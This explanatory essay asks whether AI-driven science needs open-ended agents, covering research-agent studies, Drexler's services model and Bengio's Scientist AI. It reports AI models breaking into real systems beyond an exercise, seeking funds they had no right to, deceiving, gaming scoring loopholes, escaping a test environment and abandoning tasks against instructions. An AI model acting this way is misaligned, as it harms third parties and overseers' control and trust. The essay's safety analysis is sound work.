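A television showing random static fails the first condition, because it stops getting more surprising once the observer learns it is random. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random patterns fails the second, because the earlier patterns don't help the observer predict the next one.

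AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, counts as open-ended by this definition because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who could then learn from them. Yet its goal was fixed, and it could only place stones on a board. So even if superhuman AI must be open-ended in this sense, it doesn't have to be an unbounded optimizer. Since 2024, AI systems have also proved famous theorems by working on problems people gave them, so they can contribute a great deal to science without choosing their own questions.

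Later work has questioned how to measure open-endedness. *TerraLingua* (2026) argues that most definitions make researchers choose in advance which kinds of novelty to look for, even though an open-ended system may produce kinds that nobody expected. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proposes testing whether, to keep improving, a learner must acquire information at a rate that doesn't approach zero.

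Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) reply in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that if a system's later results are bound to be harder to predict, a safety check today may reveal little about what it will produce next year. In one of their examples, an agent running on the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's email after it lost an instruction to ask first. This is weak evidence about open-endedness, because the agent had an ordinary task and lost the instruction when its working memory filled up.

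Their general argument is stronger, but how much it matters depends on what the system can do. An unexpected theorem is usually harmless, but a system that unexpectedly orders dangerous chemicals might cause harm. Letting a system produce surprising ideas is safer if people strictly limit its actions.

### Changing the question within fixed limits

Undirected research lacks the stated target of a bounded task but can keep its limits on money, time and means. HHMI let its investigators change their questions, but it reviewed the investigators and could end their funding. About 15% lost their appointments at the first review, and 28% of those who remained lost theirs at the second. HHMI tolerated early failure, since scientists' recent papers made little difference to the first decision but a clear difference to the second.

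An AI system could work on similar terms. It might begin with a question about ants that farm fungus, switch to a more promising question and stop when its budget runs out. Some changes would need fresh approval, because permission to grow a harmless fungus shouldn't cover a dangerous one. The system could choose its own questions without controlling its own budget.

An open-ended agent would still have to choose its problems well. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Science*, call solving a specified problem the "easy problem" of science and coming up with the problem the "hard" one. They describe STAHLp, a program that rediscovered oxygen from two statements about mercury. Its designers had already picked those statements from a mass of conflicting observations and allowed a gas to count as an ingredient. Before Antoine Lavoisier, most chemists in continental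 Europe would not have counted air as an ingredient. Lavoisier had to bring air into chemistry before he could explain why some metals gain weight when heated.

### A standard of what is interesting

An AI system that picks its own questions needs a way to tell which ones are worth asking. Gangloff (2026) looked for one in *What makes a theorem interesting?* by studying which theorems people single out in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Contributors mark some theorems as main results, put some on lists of important theorems and call others by name. A formula combining features of each theorem and its proof ranked a theorem that people had singled out above one they hadn't in 78–83% of pairs. Guessing would get 50%, and no single feature did as well as the formula. Adding an AI judge's opinion raised the range to 81–87%.

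Mathematicians' taste therefore seems partly predictable, at least for theorems that people wrote for their own reasons. But the formula gives higher scores to proofs that are long relative to their statements and draw on several fields. An agent rewarded for a high score could pad its proofs and bring in fields it didn't need. The score would then be a bad proxy for how interesting a theorem is, much as the number of suppressed heartbeats was a bad proxy for survival.

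Researchers already use such scores to steer AI systems. The agent in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) gets its reward from a formula that rates each new piece of mathematics, and a second search looks for better formulas. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) describes a search for simulated worlds that keep producing new images, with novelty measured using an AI vision model.

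Rewarding rarity alone doesn't work well. According to *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), a learner rewarded this way that can revisit everything ends up visiting everything equally often and learning nothing more. An alternative is to reward compression progress, which is how much more briefly the learner can describe its data after studying something. Random static would earn little reward because no learner can find a shorter description of it. But a learner that can create its own data might still invent endless easy puzzles for the reward of solving them.

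A judge's mistakes do less harm if the system can't seek them out. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and the judge's score is an idea's quality plus an independent error that varies just as much. The top-scoring idea out of 1,000 will be about 2.3 standard deviations better than average, and the top-scoring idea out of a million about 3.4, so a larger search still helps even though half of the winner's high score is error. But if the system learns which errors the judge makes, it can raise its score without improving its ideas. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reviews research in which the gap between a proxy and true quality widens as a system optimizes the proxy harder.

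People could reduce this risk by giving the system few chances to learn what pleases the judge. HHMI's investigators typically published about 25 papers in their first five years but could submit only five of them for review by outside experts. A funder could similarly give an AI system a fixed budget and let it submit only five results to experts in the field. The system might still learn to write what those experts like to read, so they would need to check whether other scientists could use the results.

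## What AI agents do with bounded and open-ended research tasks

In 2026, two teams gave AI agents open research questions and a limited budget or running time, then judged the results. In both studies, the agents drifted toward easier questions instead of the ones that mattered most. By contrast, in security exercises with a clear right answer, some agents kept going until they had broken into systems they had no permission to enter.

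### Two papers that agents tried to write

A fair test of open-ended research needs a question that is worth answering but has no answer online. Kirgis and colleagues took such questions from good unpublished papers. They gave each paper's main question to an agent, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They call this a "shadow evaluation" because the agent shadows a study that people have already done.

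One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data an AI model was trained on. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 in credits. The researchers gave the two papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The agents handled the engineering well, reviewing the literature, repairing broken computing setups and running hundreds of experiments with very little help. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also good and resembled the authors' own early approaches.

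The agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated early failures as final, and dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts can't show that every attempt would fail.

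Each agent could also send its drafts to an AI reviewer. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One agent spent just over a third of its credits and the other about 40%. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

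Leaving money unspent can be reasonable, since a good stopping rule can end a search early. But these agents stopped even though they had instructions to use what was left and their own reviewer kept rating the paper as not good enough.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a program that restarted the model, with a fresh review, whenever it stopped early. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying one hypothesis after another and also failed to make a new contribution. Soares and Christiano argued about whether a model and the software that keeps prompting it can together act like a persistent agent. In this test they did until the credits ran out, with the program supplying at least some of the persistence.

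Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The setup may also have encouraged the retreat. Each agent had to produce a paper and had no option to report failure, so a thorough paper about a negative result was one of the few ways to finish.

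### How Station kept its agents on a subject

Du and Chung got better results by changing how the agents were organized. Their system, Station, simulates a research community in which six agents choose their own directions, run experiments, write to each other and publish papers in a shared archive. A run lasts 300 rounds, and in each round every agent reads what has happened and responds once.

Du and Chung added two rules to discourage agents from moving to easier questions. One agent becomes a supervisor, which can't run experiments or suggest topics. The others have to commit to a research direction for at least 60 rounds, and the supervisor rejects almost all requests to change it sooner. Every 50 rounds, each agent also has to review its own work as an outside expert would.

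To measure progress, Du and Chung took the research questions from three published papers about how AI systems work and withheld the findings. They divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts, and an AI model counted how many appeared in Station's reports with supporting evidence. An author of one of the papers checked six reports without knowing which system had written them and agreed with the AI model on 64 of 66 judgments.

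Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent hands out work to others, recovered 15.4%. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, which explores a branching tree of experiments under a central controller, recovered 14.4% to 20.6%, depending on the model it used. An earlier AI Scientist-v2 paper scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025, but it was one of three Sakana submitted.

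| Subject of the paper | Station | Best of the other systems | What Station mostly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning inside a game-playing AI | 75.8% | 19.2% | How the AI searches for a plan, and some ways of changing the plan from outside |
| Hidden structure in a language model's outputs | 70.4% | 37.0% | What the structure can be used to predict |
| How small networks remember and forget | 41.9% | 11.1% | Why some networks forget abruptly |

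Station did worst on the third subject, where the agents had to train their own networks. The agents often tried to make the networks remember more, which gave them a number to improve, whereas the original paper mainly explained how the networks remember.

When Du and Chung removed both the supervisor and the periodic reviews, recovery on the first subject fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. They didn't remove each separately or test other subjects, so it is unclear which of the two helped or whether they would help on other subjects. Even without them, Station recovered about three times as many findings as the best of the other systems, so most of its advantage came from something else, perhaps the shared archive or the mix of models.

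Station had recovered 61.2% of the findings on average after 100 rounds, and another 200 rounds raised that average by only 1.5 percentage points. One author of the game-playing paper reviewed 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave three-quarters of them a 1 or 2 out of 5 because they dwelt on minor details.

Rediscovery also has a weakness as a test, because a model may have seen the original paper in training. This probably doesn't explain most of Station's lead, since the other systems used similar models and rediscovered far less. Still, new findings are better evidence, and Du and Chung report a few. One concerns an effect in which a language model passes on a trait, such as a liking for cats, to a second model trained only on numbers the first one wrote. The agents found a setting at which the trait did not transfer, then restored the transfer by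 training only the second model's earlier layers. Du and Chung repeated this with five animals, and it worked for all of them.

The agents also proposed a simple change that helped a model describe images more accurately, raising its score from 28 to 35 out of 40. But on 1,000 new examples, the same change raised that model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, although one of three other models gained almost 13 points.

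The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Kirgis's graders asked whether a whole paper deserved publication, while Station earned credit for each part of the answer. In both, agents began much as people would and struggled to build on what they found. Station's rule about commitment addresses part of this problem, but it would only help an agent that committed to a good idea, and the agent that wrote about the impossible detector stuck to a bad one.

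Both studies also used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Station ran on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By December 2026, the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the results may understate what agents can now do.

### Whether these systems are built for discovery

Some critics think that newer models won't solve the problem. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that the weaknesses come from how companies train and use such systems. They exempt mathematics, because it has proof checkers, and focus on the natural sciences. They give four reasons.

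- **Choice of problems:** AI needs numbers to optimize, so it draws researchers toward questions that are easy to measure. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.6%.
- **Missing knowledge:** Published papers leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical know-how of a laboratory, so models never learn them.
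- **Sameness:** Companies train models to give answers that people like, which favors familiar ideas. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models for hypotheses and found that their answers tended to converge.
- **Poor tests:** Most benchmarks ask for a single answer and don't include results from real experiments, so a high score doesn't show that a system can carry an investigation through.

Bisht and colleagues' argument about missing knowledge seems strong, but people could fill the gap. They themselves describe a 2016 experiment in which a model that had learned from a laboratory's unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at predicting how to make new compounds. Companies could pay laboratories to record more of their failures.

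Bisht and colleagues are less convincing when they play down the software around a model. They cite one analysis in which the model's reasoning ability explained 41.4% of the variation in success and the surrounding software only 1.5%. Station's results suggest that the software matters more, since Station recovered at least three times as many findings on average as systems that used models of the same generation. But all of Station's experiments ran on computers, so they didn't involve the slow and ambiguous laboratory results that worry Bisht and colleagues most.

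Jedlička (2026) takes a more favorable view in *Quo Vadis?*, arguing that current systems can already do highly autonomous research, sometimes with a person only setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Much of the disagreement is about the word "autonomous". Bisht and colleagues require an autonomous scientist to choose its own problem, while Jedlička allows a person to choose it. A research funder might well prefer Jedlička's version, because a system is easier to keep within limits when people choose the questions it pursues.

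Co-Scientist, the Google DeepMind system that suggested drugs for liver scarring, needs more human help in some fields than in others. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes it as a group of specialized agents that propose, evaluate and refine hypotheses. Google DeepMind has since extended it to plan experiments, operate laboratory equipment and write papers. According to TechFeed, people led the work in a materials trial, shared it with the system in biology, and let the system work alone in computer science. The materials trial took 25 rounds of human feedback to produce something close to the intended structure, and nobody had yet confirmed how its atoms were arranged. Another system, Kosmos, combines literature searches with data analysis, and its developers report both rediscoveries and new findings. Du and Chung note that Kosmos and Co-Scientist are closed to outside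 inspection, which makes such reports harder to check.

### How much of its own research Google has automated

AI companies are best placed to use research agents, because most of their experiments run on computers they already control. Even so, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. Google has automated parts of the work, but people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute.

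The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic a month later. He told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Both statements could be true. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six spent writing code and four spent choosing experiments and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 weeks, less than half as long. Making the coding a thousand times faster would save only about another half a week. The other four weeks depend on computing power and on the kind of judgment that the agents in both studies lacked.

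The 88% is also only a rough measure of how much the company depends on people, because a researcher who redirects a failing project and one who corrects a variable name may each count as contributing to one change.

### Agents that went beyond the task

The agents in these studies did too little, but in September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models did far too much. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises, not science tasks. Each had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target computer in what was supposed to be a simulation without internet access. A setup mistake had left the internet open, and the models broke into real systems belonging to other organizations.

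Like a bounded task, the exercises had a very clear target, but they didn't limit how the models could pursue it. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits because their writers assumed the models couldn't reach any systems outside the exercise. One model also broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon the exercise and found that it couldn't.

Anthropic identified two faults in the models' behavior: recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of the task, and biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that would have required it to stop. Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite strong signs that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs, the model continued much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

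Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often in reruns that included clues that the attack was unauthorized. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realized that the systems were real, but this may have been luck, because it continued in most reruns.

Mythos 5 needed a paid service, so it tried to find money that it had no right to spend. When that failed, it found a free alternative. This is a small example of the resource-seeking behavior that Omohundro predicted, but the model sought only enough money for one step. Anthropic found no evidence in any of the incidents of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination with other agents or attempts to evade oversight.

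Anthropic was assessing its own models and had already changed its conclusion once. In July, it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because it accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is now investigating independently.

Such behavior seems to be rare, though it has not disappeared. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for possible signs of internet access, and the search found no other incident as serious. But in a simulated re-creation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often an ordinary research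 agent would overstep.

OpenAI had a related problem with its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it shelved in September 2026, a few weeks before the planned release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. These tests weren't about science either, but a laboratory would have good reason to worry about an agent that goes beyond its authorized tasks.

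### Cheating on research tasks

An agent can also cheat on the measure of success while staying within its permissions, which AI researchers call "reward hacking". Kirgis and colleagues looked for this in their agents' records and found no significant cases. Seven of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to cherry-pick their results, but the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents invented or misreported a result five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

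Station's agents seem to have a worse record. In their instructions for the periodic reviews, Du and Chung warn that the agents have often pursued shallow rewards, for example by exploiting loopholes in the scoring and publishing trivial papers to look productive. Earlier work had tested Station only on tasks with a score, so much of this cheating was probably meant to raise the score. Agents on the new open questions had no score to raise, but they still had to satisfy an automatic reviewer before they could publish. A misleading paper that got past the reviewer could also misdirect other agents, because they build on each other's papers.

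### Giving up early and going too far

Agents on open questions mostly gave up too early, while some agents on tasks with a clear test cheated or overstepped. This may be partly because an agent with an open question can always finish by switching to a smaller one, as the agent that turned its failed detectors into a paper did. An agent looking for a hidden piece of information can't narrow its task this way, so if it doesn't find the information, it has to report failure, keep trying or find a way around the rules.

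The same tendency to reach something that counts as done could produce both patterns. The evidence for this is thin because the studies also differ in their models, subjects and safeguards, among other things. GPT-5.6 Sol also spent its whole budget on an open question when a program kept restarting it. A fairly easy test would be to give the same model two versions of a question, one with a score and one without, each with an honest way to report failure.

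Neither pattern matches the steady pursuit of more resources that the theory describes. An agent that leaves most of its credits unspent has no use for more, and Mythos 5 looked for money only when it needed to pay for something. But like the mathematical results, these studies were a poor test of the theory, because none of the agents had both a strong reason to gather resources and a realistic way to do so. Kirgis's agents could settle for a weaker paper, and Station's agents had no internet access. The models in the security exercises could reach other people's systems, but their target was too small for a data center to be of much use.

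Developers have strong commercial reasons to make research agents give up less easily. Rewarding agents for succeeding whatever the obstacles could also make them more reckless about rules that stand in their way. Station and the program that restarted GPT-5.6 Sol instead used rules and prompts from outside the model to keep agents working. People can read, change or switch off those rules much more easily than a habit that a model has learned in training.

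## Proposals to do research with AI that is not an open-ended agent

Station's rules kept its agents on a subject, but the agents still chose their own directions and experiments. Two proposals would give AI fewer choices. Drexler would split research among many AI services, each with a limited job. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system that estimates what is true and leaves action to people or separate software.

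### Research as a set of services

Drexler calls his model "comprehensive AI services". A service does a stated job, such as translating a document or ranking compounds. The collection of services can become comprehensive because developing new services is itself a service. Suppose chemists want a program that predicts which compounds will damage the liver. One service gathers data, another proposes designs, a third trains the candidate programs within a fixed computing budget, and a fourth tests them on compounds left out of the training data. Once the chemists have their program, the work stops until they order another.

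In this way AI could speed up AI research without any machine rewriting itself. Drexler argues that finding the best system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. He also thinks that intense optimization can make a system safer if the system loses points for the resources it uses and for its effects outside the task. Needless expansion would then lower its score.

When Drexler revisited the report in 2023, he thought its general picture still fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had expected. He had imagined specialized systems, but a single model could translate, summarize and write code. He conceded that this weakened his argument that general agents would be more complicated to build than services, and he thought people would probably build such agents.

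Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, argued this point in the same year. In his example, automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. Ten separate systems would cost $10 trillion, while building the general model and adapting it to ten tasks would cost about $1 trillion. Companies would therefore build the general model, and automation could spread very quickly once they had it.

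A general model can be given a bounded task, but this offers less protection if the limits fail. A program that can only rank compounds can't break into a company's network, whereas a general model given the same job might be able to. Checks between services also get weaker when the services are copies of one model. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1%, but two copies with the same blind spots may still miss 10%.

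### A scientist that only answers questions

Bengio and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI" in 2025. Their design has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability, favoring theories that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories.

Suppose a drug has stopped working in some tumors. One theory is that the drug's target has mutated, and the other is that the tumors have switched to a backup pathway. The world model assigns the two theories equal probability. A second drug would have an 80% chance of working under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second, so the inference machine calculates a 45% chance overall. A system that picked one theory would have put the chance at either 80% or 10%, and been far too confident in both cases.

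The next step is to find an experiment that would help decide between the theories. People run it or simulate it, add the result to the data, and start again. The system ranks experiments by expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the result would reduce uncertainty about the theories:

expected information gain = H(before) − E[H(after)], where H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Here p is the probability of each theory, and E is an average over the possible results. H, measured in bits, is 1 for two equally likely theories and 0 when one theory is certain. The table compares three tests the researchers could run.

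| Test | Chance of a positive result if the target mutated | Chance if the tumors switched pathways | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence the target's gene | 90% | 20% | 0.40 bits |
| Check whether the tumors are still growing | 95% | 90% | 0.007 bits |
| Measure something unrelated | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Sequencing has a 55% chance of a positive result, which would raise the probability of the mutation theory to 82%. A negative result would lower it to 11%. On average, 0.60 bits of uncertainty would remain after sequencing, a reduction of 0.40 bits. The unrelated measurement has the least predictable result but gives no information about the theories. Choosing experiments this way is meant to find a better explanation, whereas the self-driving laboratories mostly used Bayesian optimization to find a better result.

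Information gain also falls as the question gets settled. If the mutation theory already had a probability of 95%, the same sequencing test would yield only 0.09 bits. People can use this drop to decide when to stop testing, but only if they compare the gain with the cost of the test.

The measure also counts a bit of information about the color of a fungus the same as a bit about cancer, so someone still has to choose the question. And because it ignores harm, it would rate Russell's imaginary experiment, in which a machine gives everyone tumors to test its compounds, as extremely informative. Bengio and his colleagues would therefore have the system estimate the chance that each proposed experiment causes harm, and reject any experiment for which that chance is above a threshold.

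### Keeping hidden goals out

An AI that only answers questions could still do damage if it chose its answers to influence people. One safeguard in the 2025 proposal is to give the system no memory between questions, so it can't pursue a plan from one to the next. The preference for simple theories should also help, because a theory that needs ten extra bits to describe a hidden agenda starts out 1,024 times less probable than the same theory without one.

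*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the safety argument further, starting with how the system learns from text. If a company announces that its drug cures cancer, the training data record only that the company made this claim. The system has to estimate separately whether the drug works. This should teach it to explain what people write instead of imitating them and their goals.

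The other main condition is that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it. Suppose the system predicts that a trial will fail, and the company cancels the trial as a result. If training rewarded the system for being right, it could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. The design therefore uses a fixed set of data to train each version. Later events can enter the data for a new version, but nobody may choose between versions based on their effects on the world.

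A research laboratory might find that rule hard to follow. If it tried three versions and kept whichever led to the most discoveries, it would be selecting for consequences, which the rule forbids.

The paper's central result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous system:

chance of a dangerous system ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous systems at any level of training error, before training has favored some systems over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of a dangerous system would be at most one in 10,000. The difficult part is showing that both numbers are small for a real system, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't measure. They reason that serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, which are rare among possible systems, and that nothing in training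 directly rewards such coordination.

The argument leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, and the safety of agents that people build around the system. It also covers one predictor at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when several interact.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. The nonprofit started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate core components.

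By then it had published mostly theory. The safety paper lists requirements for the step that turns ordinary text into records of who claimed what, but gives no finished algorithm. In November, Be Giant still described the system as under construction, so nobody can yet compare it with the agents that Kirgis and Du tested.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists medicine and climate change among the fields where the system could propose hypotheses. It also says that LawZero is now researching agentic extensions, with the predictor checking each action. This makes sense if people are going to build agents anyway, but the safety argument doesn't cover these extensions.

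### Would tools lose to agents?

People in this debate call an AI a "tool" if it gives information and leaves the action to its user, as a map program displays a route without driving the car. Gwern Branwen, a writer on statistics and AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons.

One reason to take people out of research is speed. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only halve the total, so a competitor that removes the person will win. This matters more in fields where experiments are short. If an experiment takes 60 days and approving it takes two, removing the person saves about 3% of the time. If the experiment is an hour of computing, removing the same two-day wait makes the work 49 times faster. The pressure to take people out should therefore be greatest in research done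 on computers, which includes AI research.

Branwen's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A learner does better if it can act by choosing which data to study, how long to think about each problem and which experiment to run next. For instance, a trial that adapts to its results can often stop after enrolling a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Branwen adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

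He is right that research requires choices, but a self-driving laboratory also chooses its next experiment, from a list that people wrote and within a budget that people set. His argument shows that a research system benefits from some agency, but not that it benefits from an unlimited goal or unlimited resources. The comparison between the best agent and the best tool also leaves out the harm an agent can do by acting when it shouldn't.

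Another post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes a problem that could arise even without competitors. Suppose someone asks a planning tool for the most effective way to reach a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it carry out the work. People can rule out such plans but would then have to accept a less effective one.

### Does hard research require dangerous planning?

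Yudkowsky's objection would apply even if nobody were competing. In a 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he described solving hard problems as searching for an action that leads to a high-scoring result. He argued that a system that is good at such searches has learned general ways of getting past obstacles, which will also work on problems that nobody meant it to solve. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars well, which unavoidably brings it very close to driving blue ones. He also thought that limiting the system to giving answers would add little safety, because answers affect the world too, and a powerful plan can be dangerous whoever carries it out.

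In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs tend to become more driven as companies train them to be more effective. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

Ngo replied that evolution had done very little to make human brains good at science, but a lot to make people seek power over one another. An AI trained mainly to understand the world might therefore become better than people at science while remaining much less driven. Even if the most advanced research eventually requires dangerous planning, he thought there could be a long period before then when AI is superhuman at useful research and fairly safe to question.

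Alignment researcher Rohin Shah had earlier criticized a different argument for expecting AI systems to have goals. Some researchers inferred from theorems about rational choice that any highly competent system would act as if it were maximizing a score. Shah pointed out that any behavior maximizes some score. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a score that rewards twitching. The theorems therefore can't show that an intelligent system will try to control the world. But Yudkowsky's argument about search doesn't depend on those theorems, so Shah's objection doesn't affect most of it.

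An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not settle whether scientific research needs open-ended agents. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo predicted that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems and at many kinds of scientific research. Yudkowsky answered that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. He did not extend this to designing molecular machinery that could be built by factories made of proteins, which he considered a different order of problem.

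Language models partly support Ngo's view, because they learned a great deal of science by predicting text. Companies then trained them further to complete tasks, because customers wanted agents. The safe stretch Ngo described may well exist, but developers have shown little interest in staying within it.

### What it costs to divide research

Dividing research into separate tasks adds time and loses information at each handover. Suppose a project needs 20 days of AI work, a person takes two days to approve each new task, and each handover loses 5% of the remaining useful details.

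| Number of tasks | Total time | Total time if the AI works ten times faster | Details that survive to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58 days | 40 days | 38% |
| 4 | 26 days | 8 days | 86% |
| 1 | 20 days | 2 days | 100% |

Making the AI ten times faster cuts the total time by less than a third if the work is split into 20 tasks, and by 90% if it is a single task. So as AI gets faster, people will want to give it longer tasks. But in longer tasks, mistakes can go on for longer before a person reviews them. At the original speed, a person reviewing 20 tasks would see a bad decision within a day, while a person reviewing four might not see it for five days.

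Researchers can reduce some of these losses. A shared archive, like Station's, lets a new task start from the full record instead of a summary. People can also set the direction and monitor the work without delaying it, which Drexler distinguishes from approving every step. Neither measure helps with an observation that nobody thought to record, such as the mixture's glow during a search for higher yields.

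Some insights also depend on comparing the results of two tasks. In the Ginkgo experiments, the researchers had to test the same mixtures in both plates and tubes to discover that the container mattered. If one service had handled the plates and another the tubes, someone would have had to think of comparing them. An AI that can read every record might make such comparisons more often than human laboratories do, since scientists in different fields rarely read each other's notebooks. Drexler's approach allows for this, because a system can draw on all available knowledge while working on a single task.

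Human science already has all of these problems. Grants end, students leave, and reviewers reject good ideas. A fair assessment would therefore compare divided AI research with divided human research, which has still produced drugs like daraxonrasib, as well as with a single agent that never has to hand over its work.

### When a chain of tasks becomes an agent

A series of bounded tasks can continue indefinitely if each one starts the next and nobody sets an end point. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes AI systems in automated laboratories that finish one round of experiments and then "loop around again".

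Limiting each task's budget does not limit total spending if tasks can order successors. If each task may spend 10 units and order one successor with the same allowance, total spending has no limit. If each may order two, ten generations could contain 1,023 tasks and spend 10,230 units. A shared fund of 100 units would run out after ten full tasks. Alternatively, each task could pass on at most half of its own allowance, divided among all its successors, which would limit total spending to 20 units.

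Risk can accumulate in the same way. If a guardrail allows any action with less than a 0.1% chance of causing harm, a chain of 100 such actions could have almost a 10% chance of causing harm. A guardrail for research therefore has to check the whole plan as well as each step.

Bengio and his colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding back the results. Drexler expected that a system of AI services might tend to gather resources even if no single service had that goal, because services that attract more work and computing would spread, much as plants that grow toward light do.

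A practical test of whether a chain of AI tasks is acting as an agent is to block one task and watch the rest. The chain is behaving like a set of services if it stops and reports the problem, and like an agent if later tasks find a way around the block. Who approves the next task also matters, because a person or a separate system with its own budget and instructions can end the chain, but another copy of the same model with the same goal probably won't.

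### Observations that would favor each side

Researchers could test the claim that research needs persistent agents by giving the same model and budget to a single long-running agent and to a chain of short tasks with outside approval, then comparing the results on questions that take months. If the chain did about as well, not counting time spent waiting for approval, Drexler's case would be much stronger. If the agent's lead grew as models improved, that would support Branwen and Soares.

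Yudkowsky's claim should be tested on a system trained only to predict, because the models that broke into real systems in 2026 had been trained as agents. If such a system began to slant its answers in ways that protected it or steered its users as it got better at new science, that would be strong evidence for him. It would be strong evidence for Ngo and Bengio if the system could design something as difficult as his molecular machinery and still answer plainly when people asked about the dangers.

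LawZero could start much smaller by training many small predictors, some with feedback from the effects of their answers and some without, and counting how many in each group learn to mislead. That would give the first rough estimates of the two numbers in its safety argument. LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions, and discovering a bad result on small predictors would take few resources.
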